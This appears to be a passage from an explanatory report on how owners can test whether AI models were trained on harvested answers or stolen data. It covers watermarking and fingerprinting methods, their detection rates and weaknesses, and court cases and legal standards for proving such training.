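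For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, the method ranked DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview highest as possible teachers. Rawat and colleagues suggest that all of these models may share o1's influence, which would explain the ranking without OpenAI having distilled Chinese models. The method probably underrates o1 as a teacher because o1's original reasoning is hidden, so models that resemble it and show their reasoning can rank above it. The researchers also had no good earlier version of GPT-OSS, so they used GPT-2 XL, a much older model.

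### Choosing marks that a student will learn

The keyed watermarks in the previous section can also mark a model's answers as it writes them. An ordinary favoured-word watermark raises the odds of every favoured token equally, even where only one token makes sense. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses tokens by how much they would strengthen the mark in a model trained on the answers.

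They can't know which student a rival will train, so they use a small model as a stand-in. If *q* is the probability it gives to a token, and *L* is the total probability it gives to all favoured tokens, then

score of a favoured token = *q* × (1 − *L*)

score of a disfavoured token = −*q* × *L*

The teacher adds a multiple of this score to the token's log-probability before choosing. The formula approximates how much training on the token would raise the student's probability of writing favoured tokens.

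Suppose the teacher and the stand-in both give the correct digit in a sum a probability of 99.9%. The key puts that digit in the disfavoured half, and the only alternative is a wrong digit in the favoured half. At a strength Xu and colleagues tested, the ordinary watermark multiplies the odds of the wrong digit by about 400, so a teacher that draws tokens at these odds writes the wrong digit 29% of the time. The new method, at the strength they compared with it, multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and the teacher writes the wrong digit about 0.1% of the time. When two words are equally likely, the teacher almost always chooses the favoured one under either method.

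The team tested the method by fine-tuning 100 student models on marked solutions to school mathematics problems and another 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic setting, the tester saw only written answers and the student was a different model from the stand-in. The new method caught 55% of the marked students without flagging any unmarked ones, compared with 24% for the ordinary watermark. Finding no false positives among 100 unmarked students is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 3%.

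The p-values come from a conservative formula. For the earlier example of 5,150 favoured tokens out of 10,000, it gives 0.011, whereas the z-score gave about 0.001. In the trials with unmarked students, the actual false-alarm rate never exceeded the calculated p-value.

The new mark makes the teacher less accurate, though. At the strength used in this comparison, the teacher solved 67% of the problems, against 66% with the ordinary watermark. It solved about 80% with a weaker version of the new mark and only 52% with a stronger one, and no company would want to sell answers that bad to its customers.

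Xu and colleagues therefore expect providers to mark only the answers to requests that they suspect are part of a harvesting campaign, so marking depends on the request log. The agencies likewise recommend changing responses when a provider suspects harvesting. If the provider can't identify most of the campaign from the log, the student trains on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and the mark becomes harder to find.

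### Watermark basins

Other watermarks, such as SynthID, leave the average probability of each word unchanged, so a provider can use them on every answer. According to *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has marked the text of Claude models released since August 2026. The answers that rivals harvested in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February and June were generated too early to carry this mark.

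Such a mark is faint in a student's own writing. Chang and colleagues at Meta looked for it in how training changes a model's weights. Training on marked answers moves the weights mostly in the same direction as training on unmarked ones, but also slightly in a direction specific to the key. In one student, a small step along the key's direction made the mark undetectable, while much larger steps in the ordinary direction did not. The researchers call the region where the mark persists a "watermark basin".

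A tester who sees only written answers can't inspect the student's weights, so the test estimates their direction from the text:

1. The owner has the teacher answer 512 questions under the real key, and again under each of 999 unused keys.
2. For each key, the owner calculates how training on those answers would push the weights of a small unmarked model.
3. The owner does the same with the suspect's answers to about 1,900 other questions.
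4. The owner subtracts the directions that answers from 43 unrelated models have in common, which mostly reflect the subject and format.
5. The owner ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's.

If the real key ranks first, the p-value is 0.001, as in the earlier rank test on keys. Preparing the comparison takes about 450 hours on one chip, but testing each further suspect model then takes less than two hours.

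The team trained 1,200 students in each of three settings, using 24 model architectures with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. The settings differ in how many preceding tokens the key uses to determine which token to favour. The table gives the share of students detected at a p-value of 0.001 or less. The baseline is an earlier test that counts favoured tokens.

| Preceding tokens used by the key | Basin test | Baseline |
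|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

Chang and colleagues say that the test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, so a rival could avoid detection only by giving up the benefit of distillation. This holds for the smallest models, but there are exceptions. In the hardest setting, students built on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87% of a set of school mathematics problems, yet the test detected only 24% of these students.

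Marking the teacher reduced quality only slightly. Students of the marked teacher did about as well at mathematics as a student of the unmarked one. The share of the marked teacher's solutions that passed a quality filter was within eight percentage points of the unmarked teacher's.

Some keys flagged too many unmarked cases, as also happened in the experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. At a threshold of 5%, the typical key flagged 4.3% of the unmarked cases, while the worst of the 1,000 keys flagged about a quarter of them.

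### What weakens the mark

Chang and colleagues also changed the student models after training, or reworded the teacher model's answers before it. These results are for the hardest setting and use a p-value of 0.05 or less as the threshold for detection, so guessing would detect 5% of cases.

| Change | Students detected |
|---|---|
| Light compression of the student | 99% to 100% |
| Further reinforcement learning | 100% |
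| Further fine-tuning on multilingual mathematics | 21% |
| Further fine-tuning on code and science | 6% |
| Mild rewording of the teacher's answers | 90% |
| Moderate rewording | 5% |
| Heavy rewording | 0% |

The figures for reinforcement learning and rewording come from only 10 to 20 students each. The further fine-tuning used fewer than 2,000 examples and slightly improved the students' mathematics scores on average, so a developer could hide the mark by accident while improving a model. Rewording didn't make the students worse at mathematics either. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a developer didn't use the answers.

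The tester also has to ask about the subject the student was trained on. The team had trained the students on mathematics, and detection was close to chance when they were tested with programming questions or ordinary conversation. Detection also depends on how much of the training data is marked. At a threshold of 1%, the test did no better than guessing when at most 10% of the answers carried the mark, but it caught over 90% of students once 75% did.

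An owner who has the student's weights and the exact answers it trained on can do much better, and an older test that uses both still detected 98% of the students after the fine-tuning on code and science. Chang and colleagues treat this as an ideal case because a tester normally doesn't have the student's training data. But a provider that kept the answers it sent to suspicious accounts would have much of that data, and several of the accused developers publish their weights.

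### Students of students, and several teachers

Suppose company B trains a model on Claude's answers, and company C later trains its own model on B's answers. C never sent Anthropic a request, so the request log contains nothing about C. The comparison with an earlier version might still identify Claude as the teacher of C's model, especially if the tester leaves B's model off the list. Rawat and colleagues also say they don't know which model their method would identify if one model wrote the answers and another rewrote them.

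A watermark would become much fainter with each generation of models. Suppose the teacher chooses favoured tokens 70% of the time and B's model does so 51.5% of the time, so B's model keeps 7.5% of the teacher's excess over 50%. If C's model keeps the same proportion of B's excess, it chooses favoured tokens 50.11% of the time. For a z-score of 3, the tester needs 10,000 independent positions from B's model but about 1.8 million from C's. With an excess as small as C's, it would be hard to tell a real watermark from a key whose favoured tokens happen to be slightly more common than 50% in unwatermarked text. Even a true positive would mislead a tester who took it to mean that C had harvested Claude's answers.

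Suppose a developer trains on equal numbers of answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini. The yes-or-no test by Rawat and colleagues measures the gap between the two highest-scoring candidates, so it can fail when several candidates are real teachers. If the three score 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23, the gap is only 0.01, and the test could miss all of them. The threshold that worked best for the 19 students was 0.067. A watermark avoids this problem because the search for one company's key doesn't depend on how the other teachers score. But with only a third of the answers marked, the basin test would do better than guessing without being reliable.

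Answers from all three models are also common on the public web, so a developer can train on them without using anyone's service. If the earlier version was trained on similar pages, the comparison cancels much of their effect, but newer crawls probably contain more AI-written text. Such pages are less likely to trigger the basin test, because they would normally make up far less than a tenth of the training data. A strong result from that test therefore suggests that the developer used a concentrated collection of marked answers, though it could have downloaded the collection from someone else.

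For a model with published weights, the provider could use its request log to tell direct harvesting from most of these indirect routes. It would have the same version of its own model that answered the suspicious accounts write new answers to the same questions, then compare the student's loss on the logged and new answers. The two sets differ only by chance, so a student that had learned from the provider's model only indirectly should predict both about equally well. A student that had trained on the logged answers should have a slightly lower loss on those. Xu and colleagues didn't test this comparison, but they found their mark much easier to detect in the exact answers a student had trained on than in new answers to the same questions. A clear difference in loss would be good evidence that the developer had trained on the logged answers, even if it had bought them from a reseller rather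 than asking for them itself.

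## From a positive test to a finding of theft

A developer that trained on harvested answers may have bought them from a reseller without asking where they came from. A positive test for hacked files leaves the same kind of gap. To get from the test to an accusation of theft, an owner has to establish four things:

1. Signal: the model really does show the sign that the test looks for.
2. Training: only training on this data explains the signal.
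3. Source: the data could have come only from the theft.
4. Responsibility: this developer is answerable for using it.

Suppose an owner is 95% sure of the signal and, assuming each earlier point is true, 90% sure of the training, 60% sure of the source and 80% sure of the responsibility. Multiplying these gives an 86% chance that the model trained on the data, a 51% chance that it trained on the stolen copy, and a 41% chance that the whole accusation is right. A perfect test of the model would raise the last figure only to 48%, because a model's behaviour is weak evidence of where its developer got a file.

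### Five cases where the chain breaks

Suppose hackers steal a company's emails and post them online six months later. A developer's web crawler copies the page, and a test correctly finds that the model trained on the emails. The developer may have had nothing to do with the hackers, so the result doesn't show that it took part in the theft. The posting can also weaken the evidence of training, as in the Harry Potter example, because a model that trained only on news reports about the emails might predict them unusually well. Dates can sometimes rule out the public copy as the source, as when the developer finished the model before anyone posted the emails.

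It is also hard to prove where the data came from when a data broker lawfully sells the same names and addresses that hackers took from a company. Fake customers planted in the company's table would distinguish the stolen data from the broker's, since an honest broker's file wouldn't contain them. But if the broker had bought the hacked table, its file would contain the fake customers too. The company could then trace the data to the theft, but couldn't hold a developer responsible for buying it in good faith.

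When a chatbot looks a text up, as Perplexity's allegedly did with Reddit's test post, a positive test doesn't show that the model was trained on that text. OpenAI makes a similar argument against the news publishers suing it. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the company says they confuse pretraining with the browsing feature that lets ChatGPT discuss current news. If a search returns a confidential file, its owner still learns that either the file is on the public web or the service has its own copy.

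Passing stolen data through another model can hide its use or make the wrong company look responsible. If a developer has a model rewrite stolen reports before training on them, the distinctive wording disappears and a test may find nothing. If company B trains on the reports and company C trains on B's answers, C's model may repeat a secret product name even though C never had the reports. The signal in C's model is real, but it doesn't show that C trained on the stolen data.

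If outsiders cannot query a secret military model, evidence that it was trained on stolen data could come only from an insider, an intercepted message or a captured document. Testing a public model from the same country is a poor substitute. If hacked files left a trace in a commercial Chinese model, the company might have received them from a state body through the compulsory data pooling that Staheli (2026) describes in *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

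### Testing many models

An owner who does not know which developer has the data may test every available model. If none of 50 models trained on the data and the owner accuses the developer of any model with p ≤ 0.05, the expected number of false accusations is 50 × 0.05, or 2.5. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Now suppose that one of the 50 did train on the data and the test has an 80% chance of catching it. The owner can expect 0.8 correct accusations and 2.45 false ones, so about a quarter of the accusations would be right.

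The usual remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For 50 models the threshold becomes 0.001, which keeps the chance of any false accusation at 5% or less. A canary can reach that p-value only if the owner drew it from at least 1,000 strings. An owner who also tries four collections and five kinds of test on each model runs 1,000 tests, and would need a threshold of 0.00005 and at least 20,000 strings.

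Another remedy is to test the suspect models again on documents kept back from the first round. An innocent model would test positive in both rounds by chance 0.25% of the time, so the owner could expect only 0.125 false accusations from 50 models. Neither remedy helps if the comparison texts differ in style from the stolen ones, because that error would recur.

A court may not know that it faces this problem. If 1,000 publishers each test one innocent model at a significance threshold of 0.01, about ten of them will get a positive result. Probably only those ten will sue, and each can truthfully tell the judge that it ran a single test.

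### How the book piracy came out

In the two American cases that revealed most about pirated books, the piracy could be found without a statistical test. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on internal messages, company records, staff statements and an expert's review of the files. The messages included chief executive Dario Amodei's wish to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Most of the file names in Books3 identified the book, and Anthropic had downloaded catalogues listing titles, authors and ISBNs for the other two pirate libraries. The expert could therefore count how many copies of each plaintiff's works the company held.

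The evidence about which books went into which model was less complete. Anthropic had given the authors a spreadsheet showing the data mixtures used to train various models, then took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing over it when the judge ruled in June, and he held the gaps against Anthropic.

Meta listed Books3 as a source in its 2023 paper on Llama 1. The lawsuit *Kadrey v. Meta* added details through staff messages, depositions (sworn interviews before trial) and evidence about the downloads. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Meta first downloaded Library Genesis in October 2022 to find out whether the books were useful, and planned to license them if they were. In spring 2023, after failing to get licences and taking the matter to Mark Zuckerberg, it decided to train on the pirated copies. Meta didn't dispute that it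 used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download this library and another, Anna's Archive. It had at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

In tests, Meta's expert couldn't get any of the Llama models to produce more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests, using the model most prone to copying. The judge counted this in Meta's favour, because nobody could read the books through Llama. But 50-token matches like these would probably be strong evidence of training.

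Meta didn't need to contest the training to win on that claim, because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. The signal, training and source were all reasonably clear, but the claim failed on responsibility. The authors' other claim, that Meta had also uploaded pirated books to other people, remained open. It depended partly on how Meta's engineers had configured BitTorrent, which no test of Llama could reveal.

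### What courts have made of verbatim output

Verbatim output has mattered more in the lawsuits against OpenAI. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the news publishers' claims that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets' OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) reported that hundreds of pages of examples from the New York Times helped persuade him.

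Examples like these can keep a claim from being dismissed while the plaintiffs seek internal evidence through discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant material. Stein later upheld an order requiring OpenAI to turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March 2026 another judge ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, from before it began filtering out copied text, and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

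OpenAI (2025) said in a filing that the publishers had conceded that at most 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 1,200, might contain verbatim copying. By October 2026, OpenAI's own expert had found 24 cases, PayAuthors reports. If the sample is fair, these counts are useful for estimating how often users receive copied articles. They are poor evidence about training, because most users never ask for an old article and filters block some of the copying. One long passage that the model produced without searching would give a court better evidence about training than millions of conversations on other subjects.

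The publishers also dispute that the sample is fair. In a joint motion for sanctions against OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that the company deleted or compressed billions of conversations and replaced millions of the logs they had asked for. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September the parties asked Stein to rule without a trial on whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. As of November, he had not ruled.

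A German court has drawn firmer conclusions from a model's output. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, got ChatGPT to reproduce the lyrics of nine songs with simple prompts, such as a request for a song's chorus. The court compared the answers with the lyrics and concluded that the model had memorised them, even though the court didn't know what specific data OpenAI had trained on (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). It ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex.

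Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that both sides agreed OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. The ruling is therefore a better precedent for showing that a model contains a text than for showing that a secretive developer trained on it. The case has gone to a higher court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

GEMA won a similar case in July 2026 against Suno, whose model generates music. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* reports that Suno accepted it had trained on the songs and had extracted them from YouTube by "stream-ripping", which turns a stream into a permanent file. The songs Suno's model generated could not have revealed that the training copies came from YouTube. Courts also disagree about what such output means legally. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says the Suno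 ruling contradicts a British one on whether a model contains copies of what it trained on.

### Proof for a lawsuit, for sanctions and for an intelligence judgement

In an American civil lawsuit, the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. A copyright owner has to show copying but not theft, so the 86% chance of training in the opening example could be enough, unless the developer had a good defence such as fair use. Theft of trade secrets is harder to prove, because the owner typically has to show that the developer knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the secret improperly. In the example, the whole accusation had only a 41% chance of being right, but the plaintiff might still win, because juries generally consider each part of a claim separately and each part was more likely true than not.

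Sanctions require less proof, since the US Treasury can generally freeze a foreign company's American assets if it has reason to believe the company meets the legal criteria. It can use classified evidence, and courts defer heavily to its judgement. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act also covers foreigners who knowingly benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets, so a company that bought stolen data might be sanctioned even if it hacked no one. If the classified evidence included a membership test, the company might never get the chance to challenge the test's false positive rate.

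Intelligence analysts can report how likely each point is, so they don't have to reach a threshold. Under the American standards for such reports, "very likely" means 80% to 95%, "roughly even chance" means 45% to 55%, and "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. In the example, it is very likely that the model trained on the data, there is a roughly even chance that it trained on the stolen copy, and it is unlikely that the whole accusation is right. An official who repeated only the first judgement would be seriously misleading.

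### What a developer could disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, though they have until August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025. The official template includes the main public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but not a list of individual works. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires a high-level summary of the datasets that covers their sources or owners, whether they include copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

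These summaries could help an owner decide whom to investigate, but they are too general to identify one company's stolen reports. A developer that knew it had trained on stolen data would also have a reason to leave that data out. Staheli calls for standard documentation of where training data came from, but expects full datasets will often remain trade secrets.

Inspecting the data itself is much better, because an exact search can find one document among trillions of tokens without comparison texts. But it can be expensive, as the dispute with OpenAI shows. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search its training datasets efficiently. The court ordered a "sandbox", a tightly controlled room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs could search the data on OpenAI's laptops. The plaintiffs allege that a company witness, questioned for a second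 time in April 2026, revealed that OpenAI had been able to search the data itself and had already looked for their articles. The public version of the motion blacks out much of his testimony. By the publishers' count, the dispute over evidence took at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings.

An inspector also has to know that the dataset on the laptop is the one the developer used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to check this, which they call proof of training data:

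1. Before training, the developer computes a short code from the entire dataset. This code determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the dataset would change both.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives an inspector the data, the training code and the saved copies.
4. The inspector checks whether each saved copy predicts the data it has just trained on unusually well. Models remember recent data best, so a falsified history tends to show the wrong pattern.
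5. The inspector repeats suspicious parts of the training and checks that the resulting weights are close to the saved ones.

The new checks add about 1.3% to the computing cost of training, not counting the repeated parts. For Olmo 3, that would be roughly $36,000.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the method on small language models, including one with 124 million parameters trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They secretly added data to one of the 18 stretches of training between saved copies. The memory check missed it, because the inspector can't test texts that the developer hasn't declared. Repeating that stretch of training did reveal the added data, even when it made up only 5% of the stretch, or about 0.3% of the whole run. In a run of 36 trillion tokens, the same share would be about 100 billion tokens, far more than most thefts could supply.

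The method can't yet detect copyright violations, because a developer could add a modest amount of data in a few places without being caught. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the training data doesn't exist in advance. The inspector needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's most valuable secrets. The developer also has to prepare before training starts, so the method can't settle a dispute about an existing model. Even a complete proof of what a model was trained on wouldn't show how the developer had obtained a file.

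### Whom a modest chance of detection would deter

Choi and colleagues assume that a dishonest developer will lie only if it thinks it probably won't get caught. More generally, theft stops being profitable when the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. If stolen labels are worth $10 million to a developer and the chance of getting caught is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $200 million.

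Penalties for book piracy can be large enough to deter it even when the chance of paying them is small. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $214 for each of the seven million copies it pirated. If a second-hand copy costs $10, piracy has a higher expected cost than buying when the chance of paying such a settlement exceeds about 5%. This ignores the cost of scanning the books and the value of getting them sooner.

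A company with assets in America or Europe faces the most legal risk, which comes more from its own records than from tests of its models. Hundreds of employees may know about a dataset, some of them will write about it, and a court can compel the company to produce what they wrote. A test too weak to win a case could still help a data owner start one, and that prospect could deter the company. It would also give a developer a reason to ask its suppliers where their data came from.

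Chinese commercial developers have less to fear from American courts, which can't easily obtain documents in China. But sanctions could cut them off from foreign customers and suppliers, and anyone can run the tests on models whose weights they publish. They could respond by rewriting stolen data before training, which would take more compute, or by keeping their weights private, which would lose them users. A military programme that never gives outsiders access to its model has almost nothing to fear from these tests, although an insider could still expose it.
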